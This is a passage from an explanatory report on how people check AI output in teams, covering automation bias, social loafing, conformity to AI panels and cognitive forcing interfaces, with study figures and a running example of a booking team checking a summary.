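On average, crews failed to respond to 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) also reports that having a second person made no significant difference to either number. If two people had each independently missed an average of 1.85 events and had always told each other what they saw, the pair would have missed only about 0.6 of the six.

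This doesn't show that the pairs loafed. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplications to do, and only the pilot could press the response buttons. A co-pilot might have been too busy to see a problem, or might have seen it and failed to tell the pilot in time. Cymek and colleagues point out that the researchers did not directly measure each person's monitoring, so the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

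Skitka also tested three kinds of training. Teaching people about automation bias and the errors it causes reduced how often they followed wrong instructions more than telling them to check did. Those taught about the bias followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.31 for people told that they must verify instructions and 3.84 for people told that they could. Showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no effect, and neither the training nor this prompt reduced the number of missed events.

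Pairs do better in some other kinds of work. Kämmer (2023), in *Collaboration during the diagnostic decision making process*, cites studies in which pairs and larger groups outperformed individuals on diagnostic tasks, and notes that teams can bring more knowledge and a larger joint memory. A second doctor may recognise a condition that the first has never seen. Extra knowledge helps less when two people read the same gauge, because both see the same number. The booking team would probably gain more from a colleague who answered the phones during the trial than from another reader with no experience of it.

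Results on accountability are mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, found no significant effect of imposing accountability on professional pilots. Later analyses of their data suggested that the pilots' own internalised sense of accountability mattered instead, which a manager can't simply assign. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, cites Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) among the studies in which accountability improved performance, but finds surprisingly little research on how accountability works with automation.

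### Sharing the work with newer AI systems

Most of these experiments used conventional automation, with clear readings and one correct response, rather than generated text. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds a similar gap in research on AI oversight, where experiments rely mostly on artificial verification tasks.

In newer studies, people don't always loaf when an AI joins the team. For *Generative AI as a Teammate* (2026), Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks gave seven groups of four an LLM chatbot for a brainstorming and evaluation task. Some participants left work to the chatbot, but most used it to extend and refine their own ideas. Seven groups are too few to rule out a moderate increase in loafing, and people may behave differently when they are looking for a wrong figure than when they are coming up with ideas.

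People's own reports may not show whether they put in less effort. In an experiment by Siemon et al. (2021), people with an AI-based teammate didn't report significantly different effort, but their contributions were shorter and less detailed. Elshan, de Vreede and colleagues (2025) found in *Idle Minds* that the effect of AI on loafing varied with how present the AI seemed and how confident people were in their own knowledge. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), the interface made a borderline difference to self-reported loafing in discussions with a generative AI agent, but only for the participant with stronger preferences.

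People can even do too much when they work with an AI. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), participants made more control movements with an AI teammate than in all-human teams, although the AI acted about as often as a human in its role. The researchers think the participants were compensating for what they saw as the AI's shortcomings. The extra movements disrupted coordination, and the teams performed worse.

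People don't necessarily shift responsibility to the AI, either. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), a study of about 300 people, those paired with an AI took more responsibility for a moral failure than those paired with a human, with average ratings of 47.81 and 40.81. The difference is small compared with the spread of answers. The study also measured how people felt after something had gone wrong, whereas the circuit-board inspectors felt responsible while they were missing defects.

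People seem to check AI advice less carefully after it has been good. Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues (2023) gave 239 people AI recommendations in a criminal justice task (*Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*). Participants who had first seen a run of correct decisions performed poorly when the AI was wrong. In some conditions an outside person also validated the decisions, but this and the other forms of transparency typically didn't change accuracy.

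An AI system can also be the second checker, and could in principle be a good one because it may make different mistakes from a person. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people and found considerable room for improvement from combining human and AI judgments. But the methods they tried added little, on average, to the better of the two alone. When people received AI assistance, they corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even when their overall accuracy rose.

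In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers showed people an AI model's two most likely answers to 122 questions where the model had low confidence. This raised people's accuracy on the 46 questions the model had got right, but brought no meaningful gain on the 76 it had got wrong. Once people have seen the model's answers, their judgments are no longer an independent check on it.

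A second AI can also miss many errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 produced material with planted errors, and models including Gemini and GPT-5.4 reviewed it. Even combined, the reviews matched only 56.7% of the planted errors, according to an automated count. That figure could result from weak reviewers or from reviewers that missed the same errors. In either case, if a second chatbot finds no errors, the booking team shouldn't treat that as proof that the summary is right.

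Evidence from real projects is more about participation than missed errors. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied open-source projects that adopted GitHub Copilot as a code reviewer. Contributors submitted more changes in the first few months, but later submitted fewer than contributors to comparison projects. The study reports that AI review eased the shortage of maintainers but may have discouraged people from participating directly and made it less clear who owned the work. This fits the idea that people do less when they think something else is checking, but the study doesn't measure how carefully they read.

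### Dividing the job

The quickest response is to name one checker for each part of an AI contribution, which also keeps checkers from assuming that someone else will do the job. Suppose the booking team receives 100 figures, ten of them wrong, and each takes 5 minutes to check. If two members split the list and each catches 60% of the errors in their half, they will find six errors on average in 500 minutes. If both are responsible for the whole list and their rates fall to 40%, they will find an average of 6.4 errors, but may spend up to 1,000 minutes.

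The drawback is that no one else checks her part, so any errors she misses because she is ill, rushed or unfamiliar with the subject stay in. Two people may also both miss a contradiction between their parts. The team can reduce the risk by assigning parts according to what each member knows, for example by giving the failure rate to the member who answered the phones. Someone still has to make those assignments and read the whole document for consistency. Developers who spoke to the researchers for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) thought that prioritising reviewers' attention could free them for important, high-level concerns, which might include this kind of reading.

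Recording who has checked what could encourage others to check too. In the simulation in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), checking spread when people could see others doing it, while making checks easier was not enough. But the simulated people copied their peers, whereas the second inspectors in the 2022 experiments checked less once they knew their partner was reliable. Seeing a colleague's tick may therefore remind someone to check her own part of the work, but if the tick is beside a figure they are both supposed to check, she may decide she needn't bother.

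If an error in a figure could make the launch fail, the team may want two full checks of that figure. Both members should then record a verdict before they compare, so that neither relies on the other's check or defers to the other's opinion. Recording an answer before seeing the AI's advice is a separate step, which protects against the AI's influence. In the example, two independent checkers who each still catch 60% of errors find 8.4 of the ten errors instead of six. The second round of checks takes another 500 minutes and finds 2.4 more errors, or about three and a half hours per error, so it is worthwhile only if catching an error is worth more than that much time.

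Hiding the first verdict also discards useful information. Mayer, Broß and Heck (2022), in *Expertise Determines Frequency and Accuracy of Contributions in Sequential Collaboration*, describe how projects such as Wikipedia become more accurate as each contributor sees an entry and decides whether to change it. They propose that this works because people change what they know about and leave the rest. Mayer, Heck and Kimmerle (2025), in *Opting out in computer-supported sequential collaboration*, found that working in sequence and being able to leave an entry unchanged both contributed to accuracy. A team could therefore improve a draft by having many people edit it in turn, each seeing the earlier changes, and reserve hidden verdicts for facts that need verifying.

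Individual feedback has the most direct experimental support, because expecting it removed the loafing in Cymek's 2018 experiments. To give it, a team must know which errors each person could have found. The team could plant a few errors in summaries, or have an expert recheck a sample, and then privately tell each member how many she caught. Feedback on how many sources she opened would be easier to produce, but it wouldn't measure whether she caught errors, and the circuit-board inspectors would have scored well on it.

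Planting errors takes time, and someone must remove every one before the team uses the document. Tests with only a few planted errors are also unreliable. A person who catches 60% of errors on average will catch four or fewer out of ten about 17% of the time, so a manager who acted on one test could blame a careful checker for bad luck. Team members may also come to see the tests as surveillance, or check carefully only when they suspect a test.

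## How group discussion affects whether AI advice is challenged

Suppose three members of the booking team read the summary their colleague pasted in, and each independently has a 40% chance of noticing that the 2% figure is wrong. The chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If each person who notices speaks up only half the time, each has a 20% chance of raising the error, and the chance that the group hears about it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. In roughly 30% of cases, then, at least one person notices the error but nobody mentions it.

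If people who spotted the error spoke up 80% of the time, the group would hear about it 69% of the time. To get the same result from more careful reading alone, each member would have to spot 64% of errors instead of 40%.

### Why a doubt stays private

The member who found the 12% may be the only one who doubts the summary. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people making an easy visual judgment went along with a wrong answer in 37% of trials, on average, after everyone around them had given it. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) cites this result and distinguishes informational conformity, in which people follow others because they assume the others are more likely to be right, from normative conformity, in which they go along to be accepted or to avoid a social cost. A team member who decides that her colleagues must know better no longer doubts the summary, but one who keeps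 quiet to avoid an argument still does and might write down her doubt if asked privately.

Keeping quiet can make sense for her even when it is bad for the team. By the earlier calculation, the team gains on average from hearing any doubt with more than an 8.3% chance of being right. But if she is wrong, she alone has held up the meeting and questioned a colleague's work for nothing, so she may wait to speak up until she is nearly certain.

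Speaking up is harder for people with low status. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), which tests how well AI models work with colleagues, includes a scenario adapted from the investigation of a cargo ship lost in a hurricane. The third mate has seen a new storm advisory, but when he once rang the captain about the weather, he was told to stop panicking. He now hints at the danger to the chief mate but withholds the numbers. The scenario illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it happens. A hint without numbers is also easy to overlook in a busy meeting.

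Status also affects whether anyone listens. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had senior and junior members, and in one condition an AI system put forward the juniors' views for them. Juniors expected this to help, but many reported that the others dismissed or overlooked the AI's messages. Some seniors admitted to disregarding them, including one who said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors' average rating of psychological safety, the sense that people can speak up without being punished, was 3.17 in this condition and 4.25 without the AI. Seniors felt safe in every condition.

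The person with doubts may also count the AI as one more opinion on her colleagues' side. If three colleagues believe the failure rate was 2%, and the AI's summary gives the same figure, she seems to face four sources that agree. But if all three got the figure from the summary, there is only one source. She can find out by asking whether anyone has seen the figure elsewhere, which is also easier than saying the summary is wrong.

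### Groups and individuals with the same advice

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups with people working alone. The 326 participants, recruited online, read profiles of criminal defendants from Florida and judged whether each would reoffend within two years. The AI advice came from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring algorithm that several US states have used, not from a language model. It was right for 57% of the profiles the researchers had prepared.

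Ninety-three participants worked alone, and 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three. Everyone first did practice cases and learned how often the algorithm had been right. They then judged six more cases without feedback, for a bonus of $0.40 per correct answer. Groups discussed each case in a text chat and had to agree on an answer before continuing.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice, all cases | 60% | 73% |
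| Followed right advice | 63% | 76% |
| Followed wrong advice | 53% | 68% |
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Confidence after correctly overruling the AI, out of 5 | 3.81 | 4.09 |

Groups followed the advice significantly more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at telling right advice from wrong. The rates of following right advice and rejecting wrong advice add up to 110% for individuals and 108% for groups. The total would be about 100% for people who couldn't tell the difference.

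The difference in overall accuracy between groups and individuals was not significant (p = 0.452), as these rates would suggest. Groups were 13 percentage points more accurate than individuals when the algorithm was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. If both kept responding to advice in the same way, groups would do better only when the advice was right more than about 54% of the time, and COMPAS was barely above that. With advice that was right 90% of the time, groups would get about 72% of cases right and individuals about 61%, but groups would still accept most of the wrong advice.

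Part of the groups' extra reliance on the algorithm could come from how they settled disagreements, rather than from conformity. Chiang and colleagues found chats in which members who couldn't agree used the algorithm as a tiebreaker. One wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." If each member started out agreeing with the advice as often as people working alone did, three-person groups took a majority vote, and two-person groups let the algorithm settle every disagreement, the study's 49 groups of three and 43 groups of two would together follow 65% of wrong advice and 77% of right advice. The actual figures were 68% and 76%. This calculation treats members' opinions as independent, although people who read the same profile would disagree less often than that. Comparing the groups of two with the groups of three would test this explanation.

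The tiebreaker rule is less neutral than it looks because it gives the AI the deciding vote when one member of a pair thinks its advice is wrong and the other accepts it. The pair then follows the advice without looking further at the evidence, even though one member has objected.

In other chats, the algorithm's prediction was the first thing anyone mentioned, or members cited it to support an opinion they already held. Some members argued against it, including one who recalled that it had been wrong on many of the practice cases. An AI contribution can also change what a group talks about. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) describes a three-person team whose voice assistant gave unhelpful clues to a puzzle. The team switched to a topic nobody had raised before the assistant mentioned it. They became suspicious when another clue contradicted a pattern they had started to find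 on their own. This is a single team, but it suggests why a group benefits from doing some of its own work before turning to the AI's contribution.

Discussion had some benefits in the reoffending experiment. People working alone were much less confident when they went against the algorithm, but groups showed no similar drop. Group members were significantly more confident than individuals after correctly overruling it (adjusted p = 0.047), but not significantly so after wrongly overruling it. Chiang and colleagues take this as a sign that groups' confidence may be better calibrated. But groups rejected wrong advice less often, so they may have done so mainly in the clearer cases, where anyone would feel more confident. Groups' accuracy also differed less between Black and white defendants, by 1.8 percentage points compared with 14 for individuals, who did worse on Black defendants.

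Having members who think differently reduced groups' reliance on the algorithm but didn't make them more accurate or fairer. The researchers measured these differences by comparing how much race and the seriousness of the charge had influenced each member's earlier judgments.

The experiment leaves out much of what keeps people quiet at work. Members were strangers with animal avatars, so nobody had a manager in the chat or a reputation to protect. They didn't record their own answers to the six cases before the discussion, so we can't tell how many doubts they kept to themselves.

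### What agreement between AI systems is worth

A team that distrusts one AI system can ask others. Suppose three systems each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. When all three agree, they are right 93% of the time (0.7³ ÷ (0.7³ + 0.3³)). When they split two to one, the majority is right only 70% of the time, no better than a single system. With five systems, a unanimous answer is right 99% of the time, a four-to-one majority 93%, and a three-to-two majority 70%. It is therefore sensible to follow a unanimous panel much more readily than a divided one, and people can do so without feeling any social pressure.

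This changes if the systems make the same mistakes. Suppose that all three give the same wrong answer to 20% of the questions, and that each is right 87.5% of the time on the rest, independently of the others. Each is still right 70% of the time, but a unanimous answer is right only 73% of the time. A two-to-one majority is right 87.5% of the time, because the systems split only on the remaining questions. In this example, the team would have more reason to doubt a unanimous answer than a majority one.

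Language models may share errors because they learned from similar text or because they received the same document. If the trial report has a misleading heading above the table for its last week, three chatbots might all misread the figure there as 2%. To find out how strongly agreement suggests a correct answer, the team would need to test the systems on questions with known answers and count how often they are wrong together, since this can't be worked out from each system's accuracy alone.

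Tsuchiya and Baba tested how people respond to such panels. Each of their 348 participants worked alone on 50 cases from one of three tasks, judging whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. They answered, saw the advice, and answered again. In the main study, which had 260 of the participants, the panel had one, three or five AI advisers. Each adviser was a decision tree, a simple model that classifies cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and was right 70% of the time. GPT-4o wrote the advisers' explanations.

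Accuracy was higher with three advisers than with one on two of the tasks. The average rose from 70.6% to 73.7% for income (p = 0.012), and the median rose from 64% to 68% for dating (p = 0.002). Panel size made no significant difference for reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one for any task.

Agreement within the panel had a much larger effect on how people used the advice. The table covers three-adviser panels and cases where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

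| | Switched to a right majority, unanimous | Switched to a right majority, one dissenter | Resisted a wrong majority, unanimous | Resisted a wrong majority, one dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenter made people much more likely to resist a wrong majority, but also much less likely to follow a right one. For each task, with or without a dissenter, the rates of resisting a wrong majority and following a right one add up to between 91% and 111%, so disagreement mostly made people rely less on the majority and did little to help them work out which side was right. People also became less confident after seeing a divided panel and more confident after a unanimous one.

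One dissenter had less effect in panels of five advisers. In income cases, people who disagreed with the majority switched to it 88% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 74% of the time when one adviser dissented, which was not a significant difference. The switching rate fell significantly in reoffending cases, from 67% to 38%, and in dating cases, from 65% to 42%. When the panel split three to two, people switched in at most 30% of cases, and their accuracy did not improve significantly after they saw the advice.

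The researchers did not assign panels to agree or disagree, so panels were probably unanimous more often when the case was clear. Some of the difference between unanimous and divided panels may therefore come from how clear the cases were.

Tsuchiya and Baba argue that participants were partly conforming and partly using the majority as a statistical signal. Some comments support this, including one from a participant who felt they had to go along when the advisers formed a majority. But average ratings of how pushy the AI felt were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers also tested 18 correlations between reliance and either feelings of pressure or beliefs about the AI's intelligence. Three were significant, and about one would be expected by chance. In a second study, giving the advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone did not significantly change accuracy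 or reliance. Most people therefore seem to have followed these panels because they took agreement as a sign of accuracy, rather than because they feared disapproval.

### Quiz teams with two AI advisers

In Gor and colleagues' quiz study, described earlier, real teams settled on an answer together and then saw answers from two AI teammates. When both AIs gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, compared with an average switching rate of 68%. When the AIs disagreed, teams switched 45% of the time, even if one of the AIs was right.

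Agreement between the AIs was also the most common reason teams gave for a decision. The researcher who reviewed the recordings attributed 54.8% of revisions to it, 35.0% to the players' own knowledge and only 2.2% to confidence scores. According to the paper, following agreement was right every time in the decisions the researcher coded. This is hard to reconcile with the finding mentioned earlier that teams gave up a right answer more than 10% of the time when both AIs agreed on a wrong one. The perfect score should not be taken as a measure of how reliable AI agreement is in general.

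Agreement misled teams even more often when one of the AIs agreed with them. When a team started with a wrong answer and one AI gave the same answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% across all opportunities to replace a wrong answer with an AI's correct one. Gor and colleagues call this tendency confirmation bias and report that highly skilled teams were particularly susceptible.

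Some of this stubbornness may have been reasonable. When an AI reaches the same answer a team has just agreed on, the team has some evidence for that answer, and it can't know that this is one of the cases where both are wrong. Selecting only those cases makes the behaviour seem less reasonable than it would have seemed to the players. To judge it fairly, one would also have to count how often an AI's agreement helped a team keep a right answer when the other AI was wrong.

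The players also had little information about how independent their AI teammates were. They knew the 16 systems only by nicknames such as "Magicarp", and several may have run on the same underlying model. Two systems with different names and writing styles could therefore have made the same mistake for the same reason. Over the tournament, teams got better at choosing between AIs that disagreed, picking the right answer 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% later. They could learn each system's strengths by watching it, but learning which systems tend to fail together would take much longer, because a team would have to notice a pattern in the systems' shared mistakes.

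These results are observational, and easy questions produce both agreement between AIs and correct answers. The teams were also made up of trivia players, who are used to arguing about answers and want to win. In 5.5% of cases where neither the players nor the AIs started with the right answer, the team still found it during discussion.

### AI teammates that people take for human

In the experiments above, people knew which contributions came from an AI. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when they don't. The 905 participants joined ten-minute text chats in groups of three, under the names Kevin, Stuart and Bob. Some groups were all human. In others, a language model played one or two members, and participants weren't told. The AI members were either supportive, offering encouragement and seeking agreement, or contrarian,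 questioning assumptions and disagreeing. Groups ranked items for surviving a plane crash in the snow, debated a dilemma about a self-driving car, or made up a film plot.

Afterwards, participants said whether they thought each teammate was human or AI. They labeled 30.8% of the AI members as AI, but also 27.6% of the human members, so they barely distinguished between the two.

People rated psychological safety about 0.67 standard deviations lower in groups of two people and one contrarian AI than in all-human groups, and about 0.88 lower when they were alone with two contrarian AIs. The questionnaire included whether members could bring up problems and tough issues, among other things, so the lower ratings may mean that people become less willing to voice doubts. Independent raters also scored the discussion lower when one of the three members was a contrarian AI and higher when that member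 was a supportive AI, though the supportive AI did not significantly change psychological safety.

An unpleasant discussion could still be useful. On the survival task, people who had talked with one other person and a contrarian AI improved their own rankings by about 0.88 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups. The contrarian AI brought no significant improvement on the other two tasks. These results don't clearly favor either a supportive or a contrarian AI, since the disagreement that made people uncomfortable may also have led some of them to reconsider a bad ranking.

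The experiment didn't disclose any of its AI members, so it can't show how much difference disclosure would have made. The researchers also didn't plant errors or record whether people challenged them. Still, undisclosed AI members could harm critical evaluation. A person alone with two of them would mistake their agreement for the independent views of two people, even if both AIs ran on the same model. If she disagreed with them, she would feel outnumbered and have no reason to ask how reliable the model was.

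### Who presents the AI's output

The booking team is unlikely to have a secret AI member, but someone may paste in AI text as her own opinion. The others would then treat the 2% as the judgment of a colleague who had read the report. If she says she used a chatbot, they have a reason to check the figure. But some people may then dismiss a correct summary, since some of the seniors described earlier ignored messages because they came from an AI.

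Even when everyone knows that an AI wrote a summary, the person who shared it may feel responsible for it. Some MeetMap users found it easier to correct an AI's notes than a partner's because nobody felt attacked. That could change once a colleague has recommended the notes, because correcting them then suggests that she didn't read them properly. If she is the manager, raising doubts is even harder because it means contradicting her.

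No experiment yet seems to test directly whether a colleague's or manager's endorsement protects AI output from challenge. Such an experiment could give teams the same summaries, some with planted errors, and randomly vary whether the AI system, a junior colleague or the manager presents them. Each member would privately record any doubts before the discussion. If members recorded fewer doubts when the manager endorsed a summary, they would be treating the endorsement as evidence. If they recorded just as many doubts but raised fewer in the discussion, they would be withholding them.

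An endorsement can be good evidence, depending on how carefully the endorser checked the work. In the earlier example, a careful check by the manager would cut the chance of an error in the summary from 20% to 8%. If she only skimmed it and thought it read well, the chance would still be 20%. She might say "this looks good" in both cases, so the team would learn more if she said which figures she had compared with the report.

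## Interfaces and workflows that ask for human judgment before accepting AI output

An interface can, for example, ask a manager to write down the failure rate she expects before it shows her an AI summary, instead of relying on her to say "this looks good". A step like this is called cognitive forcing because it makes a person think before accepting AI output. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or have to rule out an alternative.

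| Step | What a member of the booking team would see and do | How she could get through it without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer first | A box asks what share of bookings failed. Once she enters a figure, the AI's summary appears and she can revise her answer. | Enter any number |
| Waiting | A message says for 30 seconds that the AI is processing the report, and then the summary appears. | Look at her phone |
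| Advice on demand | She sees the report and a button that opens the summary. | Press the button at once |
| Saying why it might be wrong | Before she can approve the summary, she has to name something it takes for granted. | Type a stock phrase |
| Short critique | A note beside the 2% warns that it may cover only the last week. She replies or edits the text. | Dismiss the note |

Making people wait for AI output, or showing it only when they ask, leaves no record of their own judgment, so a team using either method can't tell whether they thought about the problem at all. Requiring people to ask for advice is also a weak safeguard by itself. Participants in Shaw and Nave's reasoning experiments had to open the chat themselves, and they still followed most of the wrong answers they got.

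### The first test with AI advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the first three steps. Their 199 participants, recruited online in the United States, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. In the others, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

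Some participants worked without AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one version of this display added a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. The rest had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or press a button before seeing the AI's suggestion.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
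| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong ingredient removed as the AI suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

The forcing steps lowered overreliance on the AI in choosing which ingredient to remove from 64% to 48% (p = 0.003). For the two choices together, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not significant. When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing step still did much worse than people with no AI. The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment did not show that writing down an answer works better than waiting half a minute.

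With a forcing step, people caught more of the AI's errors, but their accuracy across all meals hardly changed, so they must have done worse on meals where the AI was right. Judging from the averages, they removed the right ingredient from about 67% of those meals with a forcing step and 72% without one. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) interprets the experiment the same way and treats forcing steps as an added burden on the user.

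This tradeoff matters more as AI systems improve. A step that raises accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the AI is right improves average accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, the step would lower accuracy by nearly 4 points. It would then be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. These figures are rough because they come from rounded averages, and people might respond differently to a better AI. Forcing steps therefore seem best reserved for the few claims where an error would do serious damage. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest showing the strongest steps only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

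The abstract reports that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the average ratings show a smaller penalty than this suggests. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing steps as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64), but their trust in the AI and their desire to use the system frequently were not significantly lower. The claim depends largely on correlations showing that people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong, but people who trust an AI more will probably follow more of its mistakes under any design.

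The researchers also split participants at the median on need for cognition, or enjoyment of effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised correct choices of the ingredient to remove from 8% to 29% in the higher half and from 9% to 26% in the lower half. Both gains were significant and similar in size. When both choices had to be right, the higher half improved significantly, from 2% to 11%, while the lower half's change from 3% to 6% was not significant. A significant result in only one half is fairly weak evidence that the halves differ. The higher half liked the forcing steps less than an immediate suggestion, while the lower half rated the two about equally.

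### Questioning the plan behind a draft

Unlike a meal with one ingredient to remove, a draft can go wrong in many places. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) described forcing steps for AI-written text as an open question. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested them on execution plans, the lists of steps that some AI tools show before or alongside a draft.

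The 214 participants each reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, including an analysis of product reviews and a set of meeting minutes. The researchers had prepared the plans and drafts in advance with GPT-4o. Three plans each contained one planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the output was, completed whatever step they had been assigned, rated the output again and wrote feedback on it.

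- The 45 people in the assumptions group chose at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed there, from a list or in their own words.
- The 50 people in the what-if group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- Another 59 people did both exercises, and 60 simply pressed a button to proceed.

Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, and only the difference between those two groups was significant (p = 0.008). According to the abstract, asking about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the direct comparisons don't show that it worked better than no exercise.

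Adjusting for the tasks and for differences between participants makes the result harder to interpret. In the adjusted analysis, the assumptions group had the lowest accuracy, 33%, compared with 42% for both exercises, 52% for no exercise and 58% for what-if, the exact reverse of the unadjusted ranking. Adjusted accuracy was also higher on the tasks with planted errors, where unadjusted accuracy was lower. Both reversals would occur if the analysis had counted wrong assessments as right, although the researchers don't say this happened. If it did, asking about assumptions may have helped more than the direct comparisons suggest; otherwise, the main finding is in doubt.

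Overall cognitive load, an average of ratings for effort, frustration and similar items, did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.39). This doesn't prove that the exercises added no load, but it is encouraging for a tool that people would use every day. Participants found the combined exercise more helpful than either one alone, but it didn't significantly reduce overreliance compared with any other group. A team that chose its forcing step by asking members which they found most useful could therefore pick one that does little to reduce overreliance.

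In separate interviews with 12 people, the exercises often led participants to return to the source material, even those who had barely looked at it before. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking, but when asked about assumptions, noticed that the plan seemed to rely on information missing from the task. The exercise gave this person a specific place to look, which a general reminder to be careful doesn't do. Another participant said that the what-if question "interrupted my thought process".

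Ghosh and colleagues cite the 2021 meal experiment as showing that people rely less on AI when they must consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but the report of that experiment doesn't describe such a step. Their own study comes closer to testing that claim, though its results are less clear than the ones they cite.

### Critiques attached to AI suggestions

An interface can also give users reasons to doubt AI output. *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (2024) proposed "provocations", short AI-written texts that point out biases or gaps in AI suggestions, and described a prototype without testing its effects. *It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) then reported an experiment with 24 spreadsheet users, 22 of whom said they had a lot of spreadsheet experience.

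Each participant shortlisted either charities for a grant or bad films for a family film night. A large language model suggested criteria and ranked the rows of a spreadsheet by those the participant applied. For half the participants, each suggestion came with a provocation of at most two sentences. For example, a criterion that favoured detailed grant proposals carried a warning that detail does not guarantee success. People could edit the criterion or ignore the warning, so provocations are less forceful than a compulsory question.

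In interviews and while thinking aloud, people who saw provocations showed signs of questioning the criteria and their own reasoning. Their shortlists were also more varied. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, median similarity was 0.30 with provocations and 0.47 without them for charities, and 0.55 with and 0.77 without for films. Neither difference was statistically significant. There were also no significant differences in how often people reflected aloud, how much reflection they reported or how much they trusted the system.

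With six people per group for each task, the experiment could have missed even a fairly large effect. Its tasks had no correct answers, so more varied lists could reflect either independent thought or more arbitrary choices. Drosos and colleagues describe their main contribution as understanding how people experience provocations. They found that the experience depended on the task's urgency and importance, the person's expertise and sense of responsibility, and whether the critique suggested something the person could do. For example, the booking team could answer a question about which weeks the 2% covers by checking the right table, but a note that the figure "may not reflect all circumstances" would give them nothing to do.

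### Judging separately and reconciling disagreements

All the steps so far leave one person to decide whether to believe the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a workflow that removes this decision. A person and an AI system judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person judges the case and breaks the tie.

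The researchers tested this on ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions in colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The AI systems included a support vector machine and a specialised deepfake detector. The researchers simulated the workflow, rather than having people use it, by combining judgments that people had made without AI. They then compared the results with those of people who made the final decision themselves after receiving the AI's advice. The workflow was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points.

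If people are right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and everyone's errors are independent, the accuracy of the workflow is

Accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

If people are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the first term, where the first person and the AI are both right, is 56%. The second, where the first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person sides with the first person, is 9.8%. The third, where the first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person sides with the AI, is 16.8%. Together, they make 82.6%, which is better than a person or the AI alone.

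In real data, people and AI systems often find the same cases difficult, so their errors aren't independent. The next table shows how disagreements ended, averaged across the datasets.

| | AI right, first person wrong | AI wrong, first person right |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 21% | 13% |
| Person who saw the advice ended up right | 34% | 80% |
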